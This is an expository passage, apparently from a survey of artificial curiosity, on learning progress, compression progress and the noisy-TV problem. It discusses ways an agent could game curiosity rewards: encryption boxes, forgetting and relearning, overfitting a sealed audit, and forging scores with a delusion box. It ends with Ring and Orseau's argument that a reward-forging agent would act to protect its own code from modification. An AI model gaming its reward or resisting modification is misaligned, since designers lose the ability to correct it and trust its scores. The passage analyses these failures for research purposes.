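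Both losses in the second formula must be computed on the same data. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes the usual calculation as comparing the predictor's error before and after an update in the same context. If a designer instead subtracted today's error from yesterday's, the agent could appear to make progress by moving from a room that is hard to predict to one that is easy. With a delusion box, it could print random digits for a while and then switch to zeros. Its error would fall from 1 bit per digit to 0, although the model had learned nothing.

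Suppose a learner practises on three sources of binary digits: a delusion box that it knows will print zeros, a random generator, and a repeating pattern it can learn. The figures for the pattern are invented, and all errors are in bits per digit. Before the first session, the learner's error on the pattern is 1.

| Session | Zeros: error / progress | Random digits: error / progress | Pattern: error / progress | Source with most error | Source with most progress |
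|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.10 | Random digits | Pattern |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.60 / 0.30 | Random digits | Pattern |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.20 / 0.40 | Random digits | Pattern |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.15 | Random digits | Pattern |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.05 | Random digits | Pattern |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Random digits | None |

An agent that seeks prediction error goes to the random digits after the first session and stays there, while one that seeks learning progress goes to the pattern until it has mastered it. After session 6, learning progress is zero for all three sources.

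### Counting the bits saved

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, measures progress over the agent's whole past. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, has the agent store everything it has ever done and observed, and spend part of its computing time looking for shorter ways to encode this record. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

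compression progress = C_old(h) − C_new(h)

where C(h) is the number of bits the agent's compressor needs for the history h. A record of 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1 takes 1,000 bits if the compressor has not noticed the pattern. If it then finds a rule that takes 30 bits to write down, the agent earns 970 bits, once. A record of 1,000 coin tosses stays at about 1,000 bits however long the compressor works on it.

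Compression is linked to prediction because an event to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. Compression progress is therefore learning progress measured on the whole history, apart from the bits needed to describe the compressor itself. Schmidhuber's example from science is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that shortens the description of many falling objects. Einstein's theory saved more bits by explaining deviations from Newton's law. Schmidhuber also explains why such an agent is bored both in the dark, which it can already compress almost completely, and in front of white noise, which it cannot compress at all.

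The ideal agents in the earlier sections extract all the information from an observation as soon as it arrives. A learner with limited computing power may find a pattern in old data long after collecting it, so it can make compression progress when an ideal agent would gain no information.

### How closely progress tracks information

In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) joined the two lines of research by measuring learning progress as information gain. Their agent's progress from an observation is the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. On average, this equals the expected information gain that the KL-KSA maximizes.

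Sun and colleagues warn that such gains do not add up like ordinary rewards. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Seeing heads moves its belief in the first possibility from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.119 bits. Seeing tails next moves the belief back to 50%, a gain of 0.126 bits. The agent has collected 0.245 bits of progress, but its beliefs are the same as at the start. They also prove that the gains do add up on average when the agent plans ahead, so it can still choose actions by adding the gain it expects now to the gain it expects later.

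Exact planning of this kind takes too much computation outside small worlds. A designer who wants a signal that is easier to compute has to go back to measuring the model's loss, which changes what the agent is rewarded for.

The coin from the discussion of noise is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time. An agent that considers both equally likely gives heads a probability of 0.7. If it sees heads and updates its beliefs, that probability rises to 0.757, so its loss on that same toss falls by 0.113 bits. If it sees tails, its probability for tails rises from 0.3 to 0.433, and its loss falls by 0.531 bits. The average learning progress is 0.238 bits, which is more than the expected information gain of 0.147 bits. For a coin the agent knows to be fair, both are zero.

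In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal learner's expected learning progress is never smaller than its expected information gain when each observation depends only on the agent's latest action and the unknown environment, as in a series of separate experiments. The overestimate disappears as the learner becomes certain. Learning progress therefore still gives an understood noise source its correct value of zero, but it may rank two learnable sources in the wrong order.

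Elmoznino and colleagues also tried to obtain the reward from a sequence model whose weights stay fixed. Such a model can learn from its context, the text or data it is currently reading, so one can compare its predictions with and without a given observation in that context. This works well for a long series of separate experiments. But they prove that when each observation also depends on the previous one, as it does for a robot moving through a room, no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment.

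### The noisy TV in deep learning

By Schmidhuber's account, his 1990 agent received reward for prediction error. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in the predictor, and in 1995 to rewarding the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. When researchers began to use curiosity with deep neural networks, many went back to prediction error, which is easy to compute and works well in worlds with little randomness.

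Its weakness returned as well, since a curious agent keeps watching a television that shows static, like Orseau's agent with its detuned screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) credits the noisy-TV problem, under that name, to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. The television may already be on, or the agent may have a remote control to switch it on. An agent with the remote is close to one with a delusion box, because it can replace its view of the world with noise whenever it likes.

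Researchers have tried several fixes. Some agents ignore any part of the observation that their own actions do not affect, which helps with a television the agent cannot control but not with one it can change by remote. Burda and colleagues trained one network to copy the output of another whose weights were random and fixed, and used the copying error as the reward. Other agents seek out situations where several models make different predictions, and still others estimate the noise and subtract it. Hou and colleagues object that most methods for separating noise from ignorance need strong assumptions or a lot of data, so noise still attracts the agent early in training, when exploration matters most.

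Prediction error still fails as a reward in recent tests. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. In the ordinary game, an agent that sought surprise did nearly as well as possible. They then made one colour unreliable by replacing it with a random colour before scoring any guess that used it. The surprise seeker now learned less about the code than an agent that guessed at random, while agents that sought learning progress kept most of their performance. In another task, agents measured an unknown function with patches of noise, and the surprise seeker's reward rose during training as the quality of its data fell.

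A language model can produce its own noise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a model rewarded for unusual text can raise its score by writing incoherently.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

In 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues concluded that people who explore out of curiosity keep track of their own learning progress. Hou and colleagues took this idea from the study and used it to build a reward for neural networks, which they called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM).

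LPM uses two networks. The first, the dynamics model, predicts the agent's next observation from the present observation and action. The second, the error model, predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. It learns this from a short queue of recent errors, 100 of them in the maze experiment. The reward is

r = (error expected from the previous model) − (error of the current model)

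where each error is the logarithm of the average squared difference between the predicted and the real observation. Suppose the error model expects a squared error of 0.04 and the current model gets 0.02. The reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the observation is static, the current model does about as badly as the previous one, so the rewards average out near zero.

The basic formula can reward a large network for memorizing random digits. The network's loss falls on the digits it has just trained on, even though it will do no better on the next ones. LPM avoids this by computing the current model's error on a new observation before training on it, and comparing that error with an estimate of the previous model's error in the same kind of situation.

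A drawback of the logarithm is that it rewards relative improvement, so halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one. If the network's error on a delusion box that printed zeros halved at every update, the agent would keep earning 0.69 per update for watching them. In practice the error eventually stops falling. In a test with images of handwritten digits, LPM's reward reached zero after about 150 steps, both for an image that never changed and for one followed by a random digit. A method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps and favoured the random images until then.

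Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the proof doesn't establish monotonicity, because a smaller gain could still produce a larger reward under a lower bound. The proof also averages over all the models the agent's prior allows, while the error model averages over the recent errors of a single model.

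The experiments are more informative. One used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 positions, which the agents saw as colour images. In one noisy version, a wall showed random pixels, and in the other, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. LPM visited more positions than any rival in both, with 1,434 for the noisy wall and 1,340 for the photographs. Without noise, EDT, which looks for states far from those it has already seen, did best with 1,276. LPM visited about 1,269 without noise, a figure inferred from its average of 1,348 across all three versions.

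A second experiment used a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, one setting of the controls froze the car and showed the agent random numbers, much like a delusion box with a single random program. The scores are the share of 100 regions of position and speed that the agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Method | What earns reward | Without noise | With noise |
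|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | Distance from states already seen | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | Error in copying a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| IDF | Error on features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

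Four methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's exploration dropped the least when noise was available, but its lead over the ensemble with noise is smaller than the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. IDF's exploration dropped the most, probably because IDF keeps the things the agent controls, and the agent itself switched on the noise.

On three Atari games, each with and without random photographs, LPM had the highest score in four of the six versions. Adding the photographs to *Space Invaders* reduced LPM's score by 3.9%, while EME, the best method on the version without them, lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million. The results support learning progress as protection against noise, but they do not show that it is the best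 guide when there is no noise.

### Choosing what a language model practises

Researchers now use learning progress to decide which tasks a model should train on. The model's "observation" is whether it succeeded at a task, and its progress is the change in its success rate.

A language model in ordinary use makes no progress in this sense, because its weights do not change. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that present-day language-model agents explore by varying what they sample, not by choosing the experiments that would most improve a model of their environment. They leave open whether learning within the context could count. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five language models and 175 people played a game in which they chose which of six potions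 to learn to brew. The people gradually explored the potions, with no reward for learning the recipes. Most of the models found one recipe and kept using it, or learned little.

During training the weights do change, so the training program can measure progress and choose tasks accordingly. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a small language model of 248 million weights in a text world with 25,000 goals. Four fifths of the goals were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for plants. Only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind that was possible. The program picked goals in proportion to their absolute learning progress:

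ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

where C(g) is the estimated chance of achieving goal g. Impossible goals play the part of the noisy television here. The agent always fails at them, so they show no progress.

Measuring C(g) directly was not practical because the training run had 500,000 episodes, only 20 per goal if divided evenly. Gaven and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the language model to predict success from the wording of the goal, so that practice with one lion also updated the estimates for goals involving other lions. On goals the agent had never practised, these predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success on every kind of goal without an expert first sorting the goals into groups, though a simpler method learned faster when given such groups.

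Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, applied the idea to larger models that were learning mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. In their training method, the model writes several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and training strengthens the answers that beat the group's average. The size of these differences indicates how much a task can change the model. It does not indicate whether the change is an improvement, just as surprise does not indicate whether there is anything to learn. PAC therefore multiplies it by a measure of progress:

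usefulness of a task = (1 + recent progress) × (average size of the differences)

Recent progress is the slope of the task's average score over the last few training steps, relative to the slopes of the other tasks.

With a model of 7 billion weights, PAC's average score was 0.517, compared with 0.487 for the best rival method of choosing tasks and 0.435 for random choice. With 32 billion weights, the scores were 0.600, 0.589 and 0.556. Each score is an average of three runs, and PAC's lead over the best rival at the larger size is about equal to the standard error of the difference. Testing PAC's parts separately on the smaller model gives clearer evidence that rewarding learning progress helps. The full method scored 9.5% higher than a version without the progress term, which kept practising logic puzzles after its scores on them had levelled off. The full method scored only 3% higher than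 a version that used progress alone.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Success rates are noisy measurements. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time and is not improving. If the program compares eight attempts before an update with eight after it, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points from luck alone. Over many such comparisons, signed progress averages out to zero, but absolute progress averages about 20 points because it counts every drop as a gain. A program that measures progress this way can therefore keep choosing a task with an unpredictable outcome, much as a surprise seeker keeps watching static.

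More attempts reduce the error but take time. The program in this example would need 800 attempts before the update and 800 after it to bring the typical error down to 2.5 points. Gaven and colleagues used 2,048 test episodes per group of goals after every 1,000 training episodes to get reliable reference figures, which is more testing than training. Averaging over a longer period takes fewer extra attempts, but the estimate then describes the learner as it was earlier. Yu and colleagues found that progress alone was unreliable on competition mathematics and difficult programming tasks, where scores rose slowly and the slope was mostly noise.

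Forgetting creates another difficulty, because neural networks often get worse at one task while they practise another. Suppose a model's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 80%, falls back to 50% and returns to 80%. Signed progress adds up to the net gain of 30 points, but counting only improvements gives 60, and absolute progress gives 90. Designers have a reason to use the absolute value, since a falling score is a sign that the model should practise the task again. But as a reward, absolute progress makes losing a skill and relearning it worth more than keeping it, and an agent could learn to exploit this.

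Schmidhuber's insistence on storing the whole history helps here, because a compressor that forgets an old pattern needs more bits to encode the old data. But the agent has to lose reward when that happens. Otherwise, it can forget a pattern and relearn it to earn the same reward again.

The most serious failure is giving up too early. If the error on the pattern in the table had stayed at 1 bit for the first three sessions, the pattern would have looked like the random digits, and the agent would have had no reason to continue. The same happens when a language model fails every attempt at a problem. All its answers get the same score, and *Manifold Bandits* (2026) notes that training then receives no signal from them.

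Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) measured how much this can matter in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They trained agents in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting, with 256 possible goals, one of which was the target. When a program chose goals by absolute progress on the target, the agents had a success rate of 2% at reaching the dungeon and 0% at placing a furnace after about 1.5 billion steps. Agents that practised only the target never succeeded.

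The researchers then asked a language model, before training, which goals would help with others and what an agent should be able to do before trying each one. With this advice, success rose to 44% for the dungeon and 79% for the furnace, although results varied a lot between runs. The comparison puts plain learning progress at a disadvantage, because that program counted progress only on the target goal. When all 256 goals counted equally and the agents could use only the game's basic actions, the advice sped up learning at first but made little difference by the end.

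Most of the benefit came from crediting practice on easier goals that lead to the target, such as collecting a little wood before trying to collect 64 pieces. The plain version also devotes 20% of its practice to goals chosen at random, and the version with advice devotes 10%. Random practice can reveal progress that the agent's estimates missed, but it also means the agent regularly returns to sources from which it can learn nothing.

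## Boxes that never run out of things to learn

A reward for learning progress steers an agent away from random digits, which it can never learn, and from a row of zeros, which it learns almost at once. But a delusion box can also run programs between these extremes, with patterns that the agent can keep discovering for as long as it likes. Orseau's claim that nobody can fake knowledge assumes an agent with enough computing power to foresee what its own programs will print. A real robot might need years to work out what a ten-line program will print.

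### A program the agent can write but not predict

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence of digits. If the generator is good, no test the agent has time to run can distinguish these digits from coin tosses. Yet the generator's code and the seed together form a short description of the whole sequence.

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) used such a generator to criticize Schmidhuber's proposal, and credited the idea to Steve Rayhawk. An agent records a long pseudorandom sequence and finds no way to compress it. Then it looks up the seed, which was available all along, and replaces the record with the seed and the generator's code. Under compression progress, the agent earns reward for every bit saved, so a longer sequence brings a larger reward. Looks remarks that most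 people would find this very uninteresting.

If a delusion box ran the generator and kept the seed hidden, the digits would look like noise to an agent with limited computing power. The agent would make progress when the seed appeared. If the agent chose the seed itself, it already has the short description, because the program it sent to the box is part of its own history. But a compressor that never runs the agent's old box programs won't find that description, and the agent will get the reward whenever it connects the program to the digits.

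The size of the reward depends on what the compressor tries to minimize. If it minimizes only length, the agent does not need the seed, because it can store the opening digits of the sequence with an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces them. For a 128-bit seed, the search would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion seeds a second, but running time does not count under this rule. Looks concludes that knowing the seed then does not improve compression.

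If the compressor also counts one bit for each doubling of running time, the search takes about n + log₂ n bits for an n-bit seed, while the seed itself takes about n. Looks puts the gain from learning the seed at no more than about log₂ n bits, or 7 for a 128-bit seed. This estimate seems to leave out the opening digits, which take roughly another n bits to store. For a sequence of a million digits, including them raises the gain to a little over 100 bits, which is still very small.

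As Looks acknowledges, the principle is meant for learners that cannot search through all the seeds, so neither rule describes the agents Schmidhuber had in mind. Such a learner must be able to decompress its record to use it, so it needs a million bits to store the sequence until it finds the seed.

### A message and its key

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a similar objection to Schmidhuber in person at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered Schmidhuber's talk live, Schmidhuber said that what matters is the change in the number of bits a learner needs as it improves. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky recalls telling him that science does compress data, but that the best way to maximize Schmidhuber's utility function is to build something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and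 then reveals the key.

One common kind of cipher stretches the key into a long pseudorandom sequence and adds it to the message digit by digit, with 1 plus 1 giving 0. If the message is all zeros, the encrypted stream is that sequence, so this device is Rayhawk's generator with the seed renamed as a key. It is also easy to see how the game can continue in Yudkowsky's version, because the box draws a new key and starts again.

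Suppose the message is a million zeros and the key has 128 bits. The agent has not seen this cipher before, and its compressor will need 2,000 bits to describe it. When the key appears, the stored stream and the key take 1,000,128 bits. The compressor uses the key to decrypt the stream, then replaces the stream with the cipher's description. The record now takes 2,128 bits, and the agent receives a reward of 998,000.

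An ideal Bayesian agent, with unlimited time to compute, gains far less. Suppose the key is a fixed fact about the machine, and the agent begins with 2¹²⁸ equally likely candidates. Each encrypted digit rules out about half of those that remain, so after roughly 130 digits only the true key is left. The agent has then gained 128 bits, which is all the uncertainty it started with. It can predict every later digit, and it already knows the key when the box finally displays it.

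Now suppose the machine tosses 128 coins to make a new key for each round, and the agent knows this. The agent still works out each key from the stream, but the key is no evidence about which world the agent is in, so its information gain is zero from the first round on.

| | Compression progress of the limited agent | Information gain of the ideal agent |
|---|---|---|
| First round, fixed unknown key | 998,000 bits | 128 bits |
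| Later round, same key | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| First round, key from a known random process | 998,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Later round, fresh key from that process | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |

The two rewards differ because they start from different measures of ignorance. Before the key appears, the limited agent's compressor needs a million bits for the stream, so compression progress counts all of them as unlearned. The ideal agent never lacked more than 128 bits. The rest of the limited agent's reward reflects computation that it could not do and that the key makes unnecessary. With a billion zeros instead of a million, its reward would be about a billion bits, even though the key would still contain only 128.

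Compression progress also has no lifetime limit like the one on information gain, because the record grows again after each saving. Each later round adds 1,000,128 bits to the record and then removes 1,000,000. The formula rewards the agent for the bits removed but does not subtract the bits added. After ten rounds, the agent has accumulated 9,998,000 bits of progress, while its compressed record has grown to 3,280 bits.

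A designer cannot solve this just by refusing to reward anything an ideal agent would already know, because that would also remove the reward for learning from mathematical proofs. A human mathematician learns a great deal from a proof, while an ideal agent learns nothing because it can see at once everything that follows from the axioms. Compression progress rewards the mathematician's kind of learning, and an agent can get reward from the encryption box for the same reason.

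### Whether the agent would get bored

A person might enjoy this trick only once or twice, but the formula does not make the agent bored with it. One could argue in Schmidhuber's defense that later rounds hold nothing new once the agent has learned the general scheme. But the agent's reward was reduced in the first round because it needed 2,000 bits to describe the cipher. From the second round on, it already has that description and receives the full million. Even if it is certain that the message is all zeros and that a key is coming, it cannot shorten the stream until the key arrives.

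Preventing the box from revealing keys would not be enough either. The agent could ask for a key in which all but 20 binary digits are known to be zero, then earn its reward by searching the roughly one million possible keys. If its computer became faster, the agent could make the puzzle harder by adding unknown digits.

The agent would lose interest in these streams if its reward depended on how well it predicted new data. An old key doesn't help it predict the next stream, so after ten rounds its error on a new stream is still one bit per digit. Learning Progress Monitoring, which tests a network on each new observation before training on it, should therefore give almost no reward for these streams once the network has learned whatever is predictable about the game. The drawback is that such a measure doesn't reward explanations of past data unless they also help predict new data.

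Looks instead suggests weighting data by its importance. Compressing a pseudorandom sequence would be worth nothing, while compressing what the agent has learned from books or pictures of faces would be worth something. He calls this somewhat less elegant, but perhaps more practical. The agent would earn no reward from the encryption box unless it could disguise encrypted streams as data that the designer values. However, the designer would have to decide in advance what is worth learning, and avoiding that decision was one attraction of a curiosity reward.

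Looks also discusses discounting, but to explain human tastes rather than to repair the reward. An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, so its preference between two rewards with fixed dates never changes as they approach. People's choices fit a hyperbolic rule better, in which a reward r that is t steps away is worth about r/(1 + t). Under that rule, a reward of 5 now beats a reward of 9 one step later, which is worth 4.5. Ten steps earlier, the same rewards were worth 0.45 and 0.75, so the person would have planned to wait for the larger one.

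Looks suggests that people therefore like experiences that keep them from making all the discoveries at once. This might explain why a person enjoys a difficult painting, but it would not protect an artificial agent from the box. A hyperbolic discounter gives extra weight to immediate rewards, and the box can deliver a million bits as soon as it shows the key.

Schmidhuber has since turned to expected progress. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that an agent can calculate compression progress and similar measures only after it has done the work, which is too late to help it decide what to study. They define interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress and investigate when past progress is a good basis for that forecast.

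Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the shortest program that can print some data within a given number of steps. Allowing more steps sometimes makes a shorter program available, and each drop in length counts as a discovery. They prove that expected further progress falls exponentially with the time since the last discovery. On the scale they use, ten more units without a discovery reduce expected progress about a thousandfold. This holds both for a prior that favours short data and for one that, like AIXI's, favours data with short programs, though expected progress is considerably greater under the second. Under a third prior, which also penalizes slow programs, it is almost zero.

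The time scale in the proof comes from the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a halting program of a given length can run. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on programs they could run. They tried about 120 million programs for a string-rewriting system, 34 million for a cellular automaton and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language, running each program for at most 100,000 steps. In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and the expected progress shrank as the time since the last discovery grew.

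In their theory, the size of the last discovery matters much less than how recent it was. They contrast this with methods that choose tasks by the size of recent progress, such as MAGELLAN, the program that picked goals for a language model in a text world.

This forecast can lead an agent either to leave the encryption box or to keep returning to it. During the first stream, the agent goes a million digits without a discovery, so it should expect to learn nothing more from the stream and leave before the key appears. If it stays for a few rounds and treats the box as a single source, its last discovery is always fairly recent, so it should expect more discoveries and keep coming back. The second prediction is correct, since the box does allow further compression progress.

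Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object most interesting when describing it together with the agent's existing data takes far fewer bits than describing the two separately. The key to a million stored encrypted digits fits this definition. They also suggest that in rich domains, such as biology or the weather, a long history of discoveries should count for more than a recent one. The encryption box can also produce a long history of discoveries. Better forecasts help an agent find compression progress sooner, but they don't help it tell a law of physics from a new key.

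### Learning the same thing twice

An agent can also create more to learn by forgetting what it knows. Suppose it has opened all six drawers of the cabinet and gained 6 bits. If a device then wipes the agent's memory of what was inside, the agent can open the drawers again and gain another 6. When the reward is the fall in entropy, each wipe subtracts 6 bits, so learning the contents ten times with nine wipes in between yields 6 bits in total. If the reward counts only what the agent learns from observations and ignores the wipes, the total is 60 bits.

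Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from having its memory wiped. Its utility depends on how much of its prior it has ruled out by a fixed future step, and after a wipe the best it can do is return to where it was. But something else in the world might alter its memory. Orseau told MIRI that robots might suffer amnesia after a collision, and that people would probably try many times to modify advanced AI systems.

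In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect changes the environment made to its record of past actions and observations. The agent can check at each point in the record whether it would have taken the action written there. If it would have done something else, the record has been altered.

An environment can pass this test if it alters the record carefully. Suppose it lets the agent act for ten steps, deletes the last five from the record, changes the final observation that remains, and then continues. The agent would have taken every action left in the record, so it notices nothing. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the record 100 times and the agent remembers only 500 steps. The environment could teach the agent some of the same things again and again.

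An agent with a clock it can trust will notice missing steps. The environment then has to invent replacements, which requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that agents seeking reward or correct predictions can settle into predictable behaviour, so an environment could forge their memories infinitely often, but it could fool the knowledge-seeking agent only a finite number of times.

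Orseau and Ring reason that if an environment could always predict the knowledge-seeking agent's actions, two possible worlds could differ only in what would follow from actions the agent never takes. The agent would never find out which world it was in, which would contradict Orseau's proof that it converges to the best possible behaviour. They present this as an argument, not a proof, and note that the environment might find some systematic way of rewriting a true record into a false one that still passes the test, without having to predict anything. The argument also concerns only whether the agent can detect tampering. An agent that earns reward for relearning may detect a wipe and still favour it.

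Neural networks forget even when nobody tampers with them. Random network distillation rewards an agent for its error in copying a fixed random network, so the reward for a place should shrink each time the agent sees it. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) reports that the reward at the agent's starting position instead kept rising during training, because the network forgot that place while it trained on others.

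Relearning can also be useful. In *CURIOUS* (2018), an agent practised several skills, including reaching, pushing a cube, and picking up and placing a cube. In one run, while training on other skills, it lost one it had already mastered. Its learning-progress signal for that skill then rose, and the agent went back to practising it.

### Progress on data the agent cannot reach

The encryption box and the memory wipe both exploit rewards that count improvements but omit some of the losses. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose a way to count both. (Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it.) They test the agent's model on a fixed set of data, the sealed audit, which the agent cannot choose, change or inspect. The reward for each update is

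reward = E(θ_old) − E(θ_new)

where E(θ) is the average loss on the audit of a model with weights θ. If an update makes the model worse, the reward is negative.

Summing these rewards over many updates cancels every loss except the first and last, because each of the others appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is therefore E(θ_first) − E(θ_last), the model's real improvement on the audit. This total has an upper limit because the loss cannot fall below that of the best possible predictions. If part of the audit is random, the model reaches the limit for that part when it predicts the right odds. Mittal and Gupta verified the core of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

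Under this rule, an agent gets no reward for decrypting a million zeros unless doing so improves its predictions on the audit. It loses as much reward by forgetting something the audit covers as it gains by relearning it.

In practice, an audit is a limited panel of examples, so a model's average loss on it may differ from its average loss on all the data the panel represents. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. The total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many updates the agent makes, because only the first and last losses matter and each is off by at most Δ. For example, with 1,000 possible models and losses between 0 and 4.6, a panel of 10,000 random examples keeps 2Δ below about 0.21 with 95% probability. But a neural network can reach far more than 1,000 models, and if it can memorize the panel, Δ is large and the guarantee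 has little value.

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on 24 kinds of puzzle in which a model learns to transform coloured grids, along with 8 kinds of random data. The same program scheduled the practice each time, and only the reward changed:

| Reward | Accuracy at the end | Share of practice spent on random data |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
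| Prediction error on learned features | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Plain prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| None, all kinds chosen equally often | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| None, random data excluded by hand | 0.391 | 0% |

Progress on the audit gave the best accuracy of any method without advance information about which data were random. Its lead over equal practice is small but about six times its standard error, with each figure averaged over 20 runs. The method was less successful at avoiding noise, since random data made up a quarter of the sources and still took 21.9% of practice. Mittal and Gupta regard this lower share as their more robust result, but the agent rewarded for error on learned features practised even less on random data and still learned less.

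Their tests without each safeguard gave more striking results. In a forget-and-relearn cycle, the model finished 0.072 worse on the audit than it began. The signed reward was exactly −0.072, while a reward that counted only improvements reached 1.417. Total progress was about 29 or 30 when measured on the data the agent was practising on, but about 0.73 on the audit. A model trained directly on a panel of 24 examples appeared to improve by 2.39 but became 1.50 worse on fresh data.

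An agent can overfit a panel without seeing any of its examples. In another test, an attacker saw only its score on a panel of 200 examples, and used 8,000 of these scores to decide what to change. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, almost twice the limit of 1.64 that Mittal and Gupta had calculated for the panel. The gap exceeded the limit in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, releasing a score only once, or using a panel of at least 3,200 examples stopped the attack.

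Mittal and Gupta call their result "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee", and say that an audit may leave out things its designer cares about. An audit is also hard to use for open-ended exploration, because the designer has to collect it before the agent explores and it may not cover what the agent discovers. Once the agent has mastered the audit, it has no reward left to earn. Replacing the audit with a new one would give the agent more to learn, but the rewards would no longer add up to the improvement on a single fixed test. If the agent could influence the contents of each new audit, it could ask for easy, useless puzzles.

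If the agent received the audit score as part of its observations, a delusion box could defeat the audit more simply, by replacing the score with a higher one. An agent that valued the reported number would have the same reason to forge it as any other reward seeker. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot alter the audit, so a designer relying on it would also have to keep the score where the box cannot change it. For example, a training program outside the agent's world could use the score to adjust the model directly.

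## What a knowledge-seeking agent does to itself and to the world outside the box

A knowledge-seeking agent that leaves the delusion box has to act in the real world, where it can damage or be damaged by other things. In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's code and ask what each agent would do to stay intact.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

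The agent's program now sits inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. At each step, the agent outputs a box program, an ordinary action and a description of the program that should run next. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run, which may differ from the one the agent described. If the environment replaces the program with one that no longer pursues the original goal, the agent is in effect dead.

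For comparison, Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at every step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. Exploring helps it somewhat, because it can avoid dangers better if it understands them. But according to Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never chooses action 0 again, so it would not find out if action 0 later became harmless.

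Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 6 that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is equivalent to this survival agent. They argue for a special case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and makes the box print 0, and the box can forge the reward without hiding anything else. As long as its code is intact, the agent forges a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0 from then on. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Since both agents also have the same horizon, they behave identically.

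The equivalence depends on the replacement being bad at forging reward. If the environment installed a program that also set the reward to 1, the original agent would lose nothing and have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau still expect the result to hold more widely, and in most realistic cases an agent that can forge its reward should indeed try to protect whatever forges it.

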